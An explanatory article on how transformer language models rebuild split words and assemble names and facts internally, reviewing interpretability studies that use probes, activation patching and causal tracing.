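# How transformer language models compose tokens into concepts, and why theory has not yet explained it

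## Tokens, layers and what an explanation of composition would have to say

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Nearly all current ones use the transformer, a design from 2017. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with a fixed entry in the model's vocabulary. Many tokens mean nothing by themselves, yet the middle layers of these models carry information about people, places, relations and themes that no single token names. To form such information, a model has to compose tokens, which means combining several into one representation whose content depends on which tokens they are and how they are arranged. Researchers can trace parts of this process in running models, but they have no theory of the whole.

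### How text becomes tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from frequency alone. The algorithm starts with single characters and finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text. It joins that pair into a new symbol, adds the symbol to the vocabulary and counts again. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a symbol, and a later round may join "th" and "e". *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after many rounds most common words have become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, about 30 to 40 per cent of them parts of words.

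Tokenizers split words without regard to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", leaving neither "north" nor "east" intact. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

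Other models split text in different places. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large as that of Llama-2-7b. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares tokenization methods including SuperBPE, which can merge pieces across breaks that ordinary byte-pair encoding does not cross. So whether a model must compose a given word or can look it up depends on the tokenizer its developers choose before training.

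### One sentence through one layer

Suppose the tokenizer splits the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in" into "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is" and "in". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a row of numbers in a learned table. The row for "le" is the same in every text. Models also need information about word order, which some add to the embeddings and others supply inside the attention step.

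From then on each position has one running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, named the stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The result stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

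A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block). In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified and without the rescaling steps, the layer changes the vector *x* at position *i* as follows:

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV}, \qquad x''_i = x'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x'_i)$$

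The first equation describes what the heads do, with each head numbered *h*. At "le", a head computes a query from the vector of "le" and a key from each of the vectors of "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". It multiplies the query with each key to get four scores, which a softmax function turns into weights *a* that add up to one. The matrix *W*<sub>OV</sub> determines what the head copies from each position and how it writes that information to the stream. A head that puts most of its weight on "Need" adds information about "Need" to the stream at "le". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, since different matrices control them. Many heads run in parallel, each in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

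The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the original size. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

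By this point the stream at "le" holds both "le" and whatever the heads brought over from "Space" and "Need". A neuron can respond to that combination without responding to any of the parts alone. An MLP could therefore write "landmark in Seattle" into the stream even though no incoming token carried it.

After the last layer, another matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues also analyze a model with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so at best it can reproduce the statistics of token pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The heads and the MLPs have to supply everything beyond these pair statistics.

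The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. Each component's output depends nonlinearly on the outputs of earlier components, so the meaning of a sentence need not be the sum of the meanings of its words.

### Why a whole appears no earlier than its last token

In the first equation, the causal mask restricts the positions *j* to those up to *i*. Before the softmax, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes the weight of that position exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model generates text from left to right, so the later tokens do not exist yet when it is in use, and training has to imitate that condition.

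The embedding at "Space" depends only on "Space". The first layer can add information only from "The" and "Space". The second layer uses the first layer's vectors at those two positions, which don't depend on any later token, and the same is true of each layer above it. The vector at "Space" in any given layer is therefore the same whether the text continues with "Needle", "Station" or "Jam". Feucht and colleagues conclude that a model cannot enrich "Space" with information about Seattle until "Needle" has appeared. If a single vector represents the whole name, it must be at the name's last token or later.

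Even with the mask, a model can predict the rest of a name. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". The mask also does not force the representation of a whole name to form at its last token. A later position could attend to "Space" and "Need" separately and never use a vector for the complete name, so experiments are needed to find where such representations form.

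In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) worked around this limit by feeding each text to a model twice and taking the vectors from the second copy, where even the first word can draw on the whole of the first copy. This improved results on a standard benchmark for vectors that represent texts by over 9 per cent, without further training.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) at Google also repeated the prompts they gave to seven commercial models, which they told not to reason step by step. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. When one small Gemini model had to name the 25th person in a list of 50, with the question placed after the list, repetition raised its accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent.

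The gains from repeating the prompt were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected if the causal mask is responsible, because the model had to process the options without seeing the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so length alone does not explain the gains, though a second pass may help for reasons other than the mask. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage almost vanished (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models often restating the request before they answer it. *PARTREP* (2026) kept the gains while repeating only selected key tokens.

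### A ladder of composition

Composition happens at several scales, and it helps to keep them apart. The examples on the two lowest rungs are from Feucht and colleagues.

| Rung | Example | Why the parts are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces to word | "pat" and "rolling" make "patrolling" | Neither piece has anything to do with keeping guard |
| Words to name or phrase | "break a leg" | The words describe an injury, the phrase wishes someone luck |
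| Phrases to proposition | "The dog bites the man" | "The man bites the dog" has the same words and another meaning |
| Propositions to theme | "The mill closed in March. The school lost half its pupils. The last grocer left in June." | No word says that the town is in decline |

Linguists would call "break a leg" non-compositional, because its meaning can't be worked out from its words. Here, composition more broadly covers any case in which several tokens yield one representation, whether by rule or from memory. Memory can help a lot on the two lower rungs, since a word like "patrolling" may have appeared thousands of times in the training data. It can help much less with propositions, because most of them are new. For these the model needs binding, which means keeping track of which part fills which role, such as who bites and who gets bitten.

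The causal mask also affects each level differently. A word or a name has a definite last token, so researchers know where to look for a representation of the whole. A theme builds up over several sentences, and the next sentence may change it, so there is no equivalent place to look.

### Features, patches and probes

Here, a concept is whatever a representation stands for that stays the same across many wordings, though researchers disagree on how to define it formally. Four other terms are common in research on concepts inside models.

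A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as being about Seattle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, requires that a feature correlate with a concept and that changing the feature also change the behaviour associated with that concept.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting many features share each neuron. The usual evidence for it is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

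Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. If copying the vector at "le" from the Space Needle sentence into a run about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from Paris to Seattle, then that vector carries information that the model uses.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since a vector can hold information that no later layer reads.

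### Four meanings of "explaining composition"

Suppose a model receives the tokens "pat" and "rolling" and continues as if it had received a single word for keeping guard. Explaining this could mean any of four things.

One is to locate the components responsible, such as particular attention heads or an MLP, at a specific layer and position. Patching is the natural tool for this. Its results are causal but often partial. Transformers tend to spread information redundantly, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a set of connected components isolated for some behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

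Someone who knows that a certain MLP combines "pat" and "rolling" does not yet know what operation it performs. It might add two vectors, fetch a stored entry or apply some transformation without a familiar name. Barez and colleagues state that finding where a model holds information does not reveal how the model computes it. With a correct description of the operation, we could also predict the vector of a whole from the vectors of its two parts, before anyone had measured it.

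A mathematician may instead want to prove results about expressivity, meaning whether any setting of the weights lets a transformer of a given depth and width compute the required function. Barez and colleagues trace such questions back to Minsky and Papert, who studied in 1969 which functions particular neural networks could represent. A proof that no suitable weights exist applies to every trained model that meets its assumptions. This makes it stronger than a proof that they do exist, which doesn't show whether training will find them.

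The most demanding explanation would derive composition from the statistics of text and the learning procedure, including why the model must acquire this operation, at about what point in training, and after about how many examples. So far, researchers have mostly made observations. Barez and colleagues report that networks learn simple statistics, such as how often tokens occur and which ones occur together, before more complex ones, and that features for surface properties of tokens form before abstract ones. A theory would have to explain this order, and why training goes beyond surface statistics at all.

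The evidence is very uneven across these four meanings and across the levels of the ladder. Proofs and learning theory deal mainly with formal tasks and artificial grammars, which have exactly known answers but contain no idioms or themes such as a town's decline. Few experiments on real models study themes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) looked inside models for the frames through which people see political questions, and found that none of the earlier mechanistic studies it reviewed had examined framing.

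The lowest rung, where the pieces of a split word are combined, has by far the most detailed causal evidence. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching on twelve models to find where this process, known as detokenization, happens. They had to limit the test to English words that the tokenizer could have left whole, because only those have an intact version for comparison. This excludes words like "Northeastern", which Llama-2-7b always receives in pieces.

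## How models rebuild words that were split into pieces

Models do most of their detokenization, such as combining "pat" and "rolling" into "patrolling", at the last piece of the word and within the first few layers. The early evidence came from single neurons and from methods that read words out of internal vectors. Experiments published in 2026 traced much of the process to particular attention heads and MLPs.

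### Signs of an inner lexicon

Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the term detokenization in *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had trained models with an activation function meant to make single neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers, they found neurons that fire on the last piece of a split word. For example, one fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Some neurons near the output do the reverse. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. The researchers called these findings very preliminary. They had looked at the passages on which each neuron fired most strongly, and this method cannot show whether the model depends on that neuron.

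To test whether the vector at a word's last piece collects a record of the earlier pieces, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position and the tokens shortly before it. At the last pieces of split words and names, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the current token, while other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues called the effect token erasure and interpreted it as a sign of a process that replaces the pieces with a representation of the word.

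They also tried to use erasure to list the words a model knows. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, 45 per cent of which were split words or names. But the method missed the great majority of the split words in those articles, so although erasure is clear on average, it doesn't reliably detect individual words.

The name may also overstate what happens. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) multiplied last-token vectors from Llama-2-7b by the weights of attention heads that copy exact tokens. Arithmetic that depends on spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", gave the right answer ("dancing") more often with the resulting vectors than with the raw ones. They did not report results for split words separately, so this does not directly contradict the probes, but it suggests that information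 about the written form can survive in a part of the vector where an ordinary probe fails to find it.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word in the vector at its last piece. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compared vectors at the last piece could not distinguish words from nonwords in the first layers of Llama-2-7b, but reached 89 per cent accuracy by layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, its accuracy reached only 61 per cent. The difference between words and nonwords therefore depends on the word being complete, not only on pieces that often occur together.

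Kaplan and colleagues then took words that the tokenizer normally splits and copied the vector at each word's last piece into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. When given one vector from layer 5, 6 or 7 instead of the word's several tokens, Llama-2-7b wrote out every piece of the original word in up to 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. Those words may be missing from what Kaplan and colleagues call the model's inner lexicon, or the prompt may have failed to retrieve them.

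They proposed that attention first gathers the pieces and that MLPs then retrieve the word. In two-piece words, the last piece attended strongly to the one before it in the first two or three layers, and then the attention weight fell by up to 90 per cent. To test the MLPs, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and, in about 5 per cent of the layers, removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word. The share of words they could identify from the last piece fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing random MLP outputs made little difference.

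This test is partly circular, since the researchers removed outputs that resembled the word and then measured resemblance to the word. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing whether the model can name a country's capital when the country's name is split. The model answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. Removing random outputs lowered this to 74 per cent, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent.

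None of this explains how an attention head finds the right piece to attend to. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out part of the answer for the smallest GPT-2 model without running it. GPT-2 adds a token embedding *e* and a position embedding *p* before the first layer, so the score with which position *i* attends to position *j* breaks up into separate terms:

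$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \text{four other terms}$$

Here *W* combines the head's query and key matrices, and the σ terms are rescaling factors. The term with two token embeddings measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. For one head and the current token "iens", the token with the highest affinity in the vocabulary of 50,257 was "sap", followed by "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The terms that involve only positions favour nearby tokens. Together, the affinity and position terms direct attention to a nearby token that is likely to belong to the same word.

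Kamoda and colleagues note that this is only part of the process. A word that the tokenizer leaves whole needs no rebuilding, so something should switch the behaviour off for such words, but they did not find what it is.

### A measure of success

To go further, Busigin and Pinter needed cases with a known right answer. For their main experiments they took 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7b has in its vocabulary as single tokens and split them artificially. They ran the model on the intact word and on the split version, and compared the two vectors at layer 30 of 32. They call the result canonicity:

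$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{intact word}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model has rebuilt the word. Busigin and Pinter measured this at layer 30 because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

Splits with higher canonicity also change the model's predictions less. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth.

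Llama-2-7b can rebuild the word "advanced" from one split but not from another. After "ad" and "vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" and "d", it continues as if the "d" had begun a new word, predicting "raft" and "iet" to form "draft" or "diet".

Surprisingly, the split that fails is the one a linguist would choose. The same is true of "shown", where "sh" and "own" reach a canonicity of 0.96 while "show" and "n" reach 0.29. Busigin and Pinter picked "shown" from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst splits, so such cases may not be typical. They do show that the model can fail to put a word back together even when the split falls at a meaningful boundary.

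### Swapping vectors between words

Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones. Some pairs share the last piece. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" (canonicity 0.91), but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Both runs start from the same embedding at the second position, so any difference there must come from the first position through attention.

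Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" and "lder" (0.94) compared with "fo" and "od" (0.51). In these pairs, attention can copy the same information from the first position, and the runs differ in the embedding at the second position. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each type.

The main experiment works as follows. The model processes "err" and "or" as usual up to the attention heads of layer 1, which is the second layer because the count starts at zero. Busigin and Pinter replace what the heads write at "or" with what they wrote there in the run on "po" and "or". The rest of the computation then continues normally, with "err" still in the first position. At layer 30, they measure how close the vector at "or" has come to that of the intact word "poor":

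$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each *c* is a similarity to "poor", the word from the successful run. A result of 0 per cent means the patch had no effect, and 100 per cent means the model rebuilt "poor" as well as it does from that word's own pieces.

The patch closed an average of 53 per cent of the gap across all pairs that share the last piece. No other single component had as large an effect, and patching anything in layer 0 had no effect. For pairs that share the first piece, the same patch had almost no effect, and the MLP of layer 1 was the important component instead.

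| Example pair | What differs | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | First piece | 53% | At most 28% (layer 2) |
| "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | Second piece | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

The attention patch also changed the model's predictions. In the failed runs, the most likely next token matched the one predicted after the intact word in the successful run only 3.5 per cent of the time. The patch raised this to 27.6 per cent, while a vector from an unrelated word left it at 3.9 per cent. Busigin and Pinter also tried the patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. The heads therefore contribute far more when the second token completes a word.

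The 1 per cent for attention is expected if the heads carry information about the first piece, because that piece is the same in both runs. The 53 per cent for the MLP does not on its own show that the MLP combines the pieces. An MLP that used nothing from "fo" would still produce different outputs for "lder" and "od", and patching in its output for "lder" could also move the result towards "folder". The pairs that share the last piece provide better evidence. In those pairs, the MLPs at the second position can differ only because of what attention brought over, and patching one of them still closes up to 28 per cent of the gap.

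Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 carry most of the attention signal. Patching head 27 closed 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent. Patching all three closed 39 per cent, more than the sum of those two results. The effect comes from the content the heads copy from the first piece, since changing only where they attend made a negligible difference.

What these heads write is not yet the word. Its average cosine similarity to the embedding of the intact word is only 0.053, though for the other heads it is slightly negative. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge in the right direction. For "poor", their account then runs like this:

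1. In layer 1, a few heads at "or" copy information specific to "po" into the stream there.
2. The MLP of the same layer transforms the sum of this signal and the vector already at "or". When Busigin and Pinter set its output to zero, the canonicity of successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the MLP of layer 0 did similar damage.
3. By the end of layer 2, the vector at "or" carries enough to close 80 per cent of the gap. Removing any single MLP after layer 3 has little effect.

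Later layers use the rebuilt word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or names from earlier in a text by attending to their last pieces. Disabling these heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. Disabling a different set of heads, which copy token by token, left the model able to translate but not to repeat nonsense, and it sometimes paraphrased sentences it was told to copy. The model can therefore use the pieces and the whole word separately.

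### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, but the number of layers does not grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differ only in their first piece, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". In Llama-2-7b, the vector at the last piece closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

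The middle pieces carry information about the first piece to the end of the word. Busigin and Pinter showed this by replacing the vector at a middle piece in a successful run with the one from the failed run. The middle piece was the same in both runs, so any damage at the end of the word had to come from information about the first piece that had passed through the middle. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle vectors together did up to 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. The middle pieces can evidently compensate for one another in part, which may explain why each extra piece makes so little difference.

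Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, saw a similar progression in words that tokenizers split in normal use. They decoded internal vectors much as Kaplan and colleagues had, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Its tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode the fragment "Lay" at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name at "la" in the fifth. Mehta and colleagues found such intermediate fragments in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

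Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them, attention transmitted information from the first piece, and MLPs close to that point composed the word. The number of layers this took varied with how the model represents word order. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, a less common method, lowers each score in proportion to the distance. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position and must compute distances from those vectors.

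| How the model represents order | Models tested | Layer at which 80% of the gap closes, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-J, Pythia) | 6 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM) | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT) | 5 | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Pythia-410M, the smallest model, needed 3 layers for words split into two pieces, while OPT-6.7B needed 10. GPT-J and GPT-Neo come closer to a fair comparison because they share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J, which uses rotary position encoding, reached the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned position embeddings, reached it at layer 5.

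Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to distances can pick out the previous piece in one step, while the other models first have to recover the distance over several layers. They have not tested this. The twelve existing models differ in many ways at once, so a proper test would train two models that are identical except for this one choice. The weights of the small GPT-2 also complicate the explanation, since Kamoda and colleagues found that its first layer already favours nearby tokens that belong together. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, only 2 per cent of the gap had closed by the end of layer 1, so attending to the right piece is evidently not enough to complete the word.

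### Predicting failure from the early layers

If the early layers largely determine whether the model rebuilds a split word, the outcome should be predictable from their vectors long before layer 30. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, they averaged the vectors of splits the model successfully rebuilt into words, averaged those of splits it failed to rebuild, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new split by how far its vector lies along that direction.

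In random pairs of one successful and one failed split, the successful one scored higher 94 per cent of the time. A probe trained on split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 97 per cent. When Busigin and Pinter applied the direction from isolated words to different words in sentences, it reached 91 per cent. In the other models, the results for isolated words ranged from about 76 to 94 per cent.

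The task was easier than it would be in practice, because it included only the top and bottom fifths of the splits, leaving out the middle 60 per cent. Still, a program could use such a score to flag a split like "advance" and "d" before the model produces any text. Developers could also use it to compare tokenizers without relying on the finished model's performance.

### Stored words or a continuous transformation

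The experiments locate the process, but they leave open what the MLP does with the two pieces. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers one answer. It treats each neuron as a small memory, with the pattern it detects as the key and the vector it adds to the stream as the value. The output of the layer is a weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

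The weight *m* is the neuron's activation. On this view, the pieces of "poor" together form a pattern that retrieves stored vectors for the word.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the layer 1 MLP applies a continuous transformation rather than retrieving a discrete entry. They multiplied the MLP's output at the second piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal setting of α = 1, and then declined. They found no threshold, plateau or step.

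The conclusion does not follow from this experiment. Multiplying the output by α scales every term of the sum by the same amount, whatever determined the weights. A sum of many stored vectors would therefore respond smoothly, and so would a single one. Suppose that the MLP behaved like a dictionary and returned exactly one stored vector *v*. The stream would then hold *x* + α*v*, which moves along a straight line as α grows. If *x* is (1, 0), *v* is (0, 1) and the intact word is (1, 1), the cosine similarity is

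$$\frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

This equals 0.71 at α = 0, reaches 1 at α = 1 and falls to 0.86 at α = 4, so a pure lookup would produce the same rise and decline. Canonicity is measured at layer 30, so the smooth curve shows that the layers in between respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but it gives little evidence about how the MLP computed that output.

Busigin and Pinter also reject a narrower version than others have proposed. The 2020 formula already describes a graded sum, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same form. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors for each word and can store a word in more than one layer.

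A more telling experiment would vary the MLP's input by keeping "or" fixed and gradually changing the attention signal from that of "err" to that of "po". This would show whether the output shifts gradually or switches abruptly from one word to the other. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) did something similar with whole prompts, moving gradually between the vectors of two prompts after the first layer. The model's output barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after longer training. Nobody has yet established whether such abrupt switches also occur when models rebuild words.

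A layer whose output changes gradually with its input could still be retrieving stored entries. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a 2022 study of how models recall facts, notes that any matrix can serve as a store. Given a set of keys and values, one can solve for a matrix that maps each key approximately to its value, and the matrix's output changes linearly as the input moves from one key to another. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews the stronger result that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as a memory that holds all the layer's training inputs together with the corresponding error signals.

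A model must store some associations in its weights, because no general rule leads from "po" and "or" to the meaning of "poor". It remains unclear how much different words share the operations that combine their pieces. A single operation could handle "ing" for thousands of verbs, while "poor" may need its own entry.

Experiments seem to conflict over how much rebuilding a word depends on particular MLPs. Busigin and Pinter found that canonicity stayed above 0.93 when they removed any single MLP after layer 3. Kaplan and colleagues, who place word retrieval at layer 3 or 4 and beyond, did great damage by removing a few MLP outputs. The two studies use different measures. Kaplan and colleagues count a word only if it is the nearest entry in the vocabulary, and a small shift can change which entry is nearest. They also chose which layers to remove for each word individually. If different words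 depend on different layers, as one would expect of stored entries, then removing the same layer for all words and averaging the results would hide that dependence.

### Unusual splits and other languages

The patching experiments artificially split words that the model would normally receive whole, so it has hardly ever seen these splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions cope well with such input. The models kept up to 93.4 per cent of their performance on 20 benchmarks when the text was split randomly, and 90.8 per cent when it was split into characters.

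Models without that further training also interpreted the text correctly, but they continued it as if it contained spelling mistakes and soon produced nonsense. Busigin and Pinter may therefore have partly observed how a model repairs text that looks misspelt. Kaplan and colleagues found signs that repairing misspelt words is related to rebuilding split ones. When they introduced typos into words, they could still recover about 40 per cent of the correctly spelt originals from the last piece, with a similar pattern across the layers.

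Canonicity counts a word as rebuilt only if its vector resembles the one for the intact token, but a model could represent the word differently and still use it correctly. Even in the fifth of splits with the lowest canonicity, the model's top prediction was right about a quarter of the time. Models may also differ in how they build words. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) sorted six models into three groups by how the vectors of words relate to those of their pieces.

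Models have to do much more detokenization in languages other than English. Mehta and colleagues calculated that the Qwen3 tokenizer needs over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, and about ten times as many for Odia, another Indian language. In scripts that are rare in the training data, a token may be only part of a character.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a model that reassembles Arabic words from their fragments in layers 0 to 3, before it processes meaning. Even so, by layers 5 and 6 the model used the same shared representations for Arabic as for the other languages. However, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect of unusual splits varies greatly between languages, models and tasks, and that stronger models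 are not automatically more robust.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare words, technical terms and names, which depend on detokenization the most because the tokenizer always splits them. Kaplan et al. and Mehta et al. decoded many of these words from their last pieces, but nobody has been able to repeat the patching experiments on them.

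## How names, idioms and relations between words are assembled

A name like "Space Needle" has no single-token version to compare it with, so researchers have tested whether the model can recall facts about the thing named. Similar interventions work for idioms, questions that chain two facts, and short texts about who has what. But the experiments depend more on artificial prompts as they move further from single words.

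### Names collect facts at their last token

In 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers. In a normal run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers then added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually ruins the prediction. In further runs they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its normal value. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it brings back:

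$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one vector restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

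The researchers also changed the weights of one MLP so that the model gave Paris as the location of the Space Needle. Such edits nearly always worked, which seemed to confirm that the MLPs in this region store the facts. But in 2023 Hase and colleagues showed that edits also work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores it.

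Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used the logit lens to study what the vector at a name's last token contains. This method multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with about 4 per cent for the averaged embeddings of a name's tokens. Removing the outputs of ten successive early MLPs at that position lowered the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

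In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the causal mask prevents "is owned by" from influencing the vectors of the name. Those vectors therefore cannot be tailored to the question of ownership, and they gather many facts about the name. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in the upper layers usually select the relevant fact. For 68 per cent of prompts, the output of an attention layer at the last position ranked the right answer first, although that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector of the name. The heads evidently do more than copy. However, these rankings come from the logit lens, which is only approximate, especially in early layers.

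Later studies have mostly confirmed the position but not the component. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the largest effect at the last token of the name. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. Their tests did not fully agree on this. Holding those attention layers in their noisy state barely changed the result, but zeroing their outputs did show a contribution. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both MLPs and attention matter at the tokens of the name in every language model it tested.

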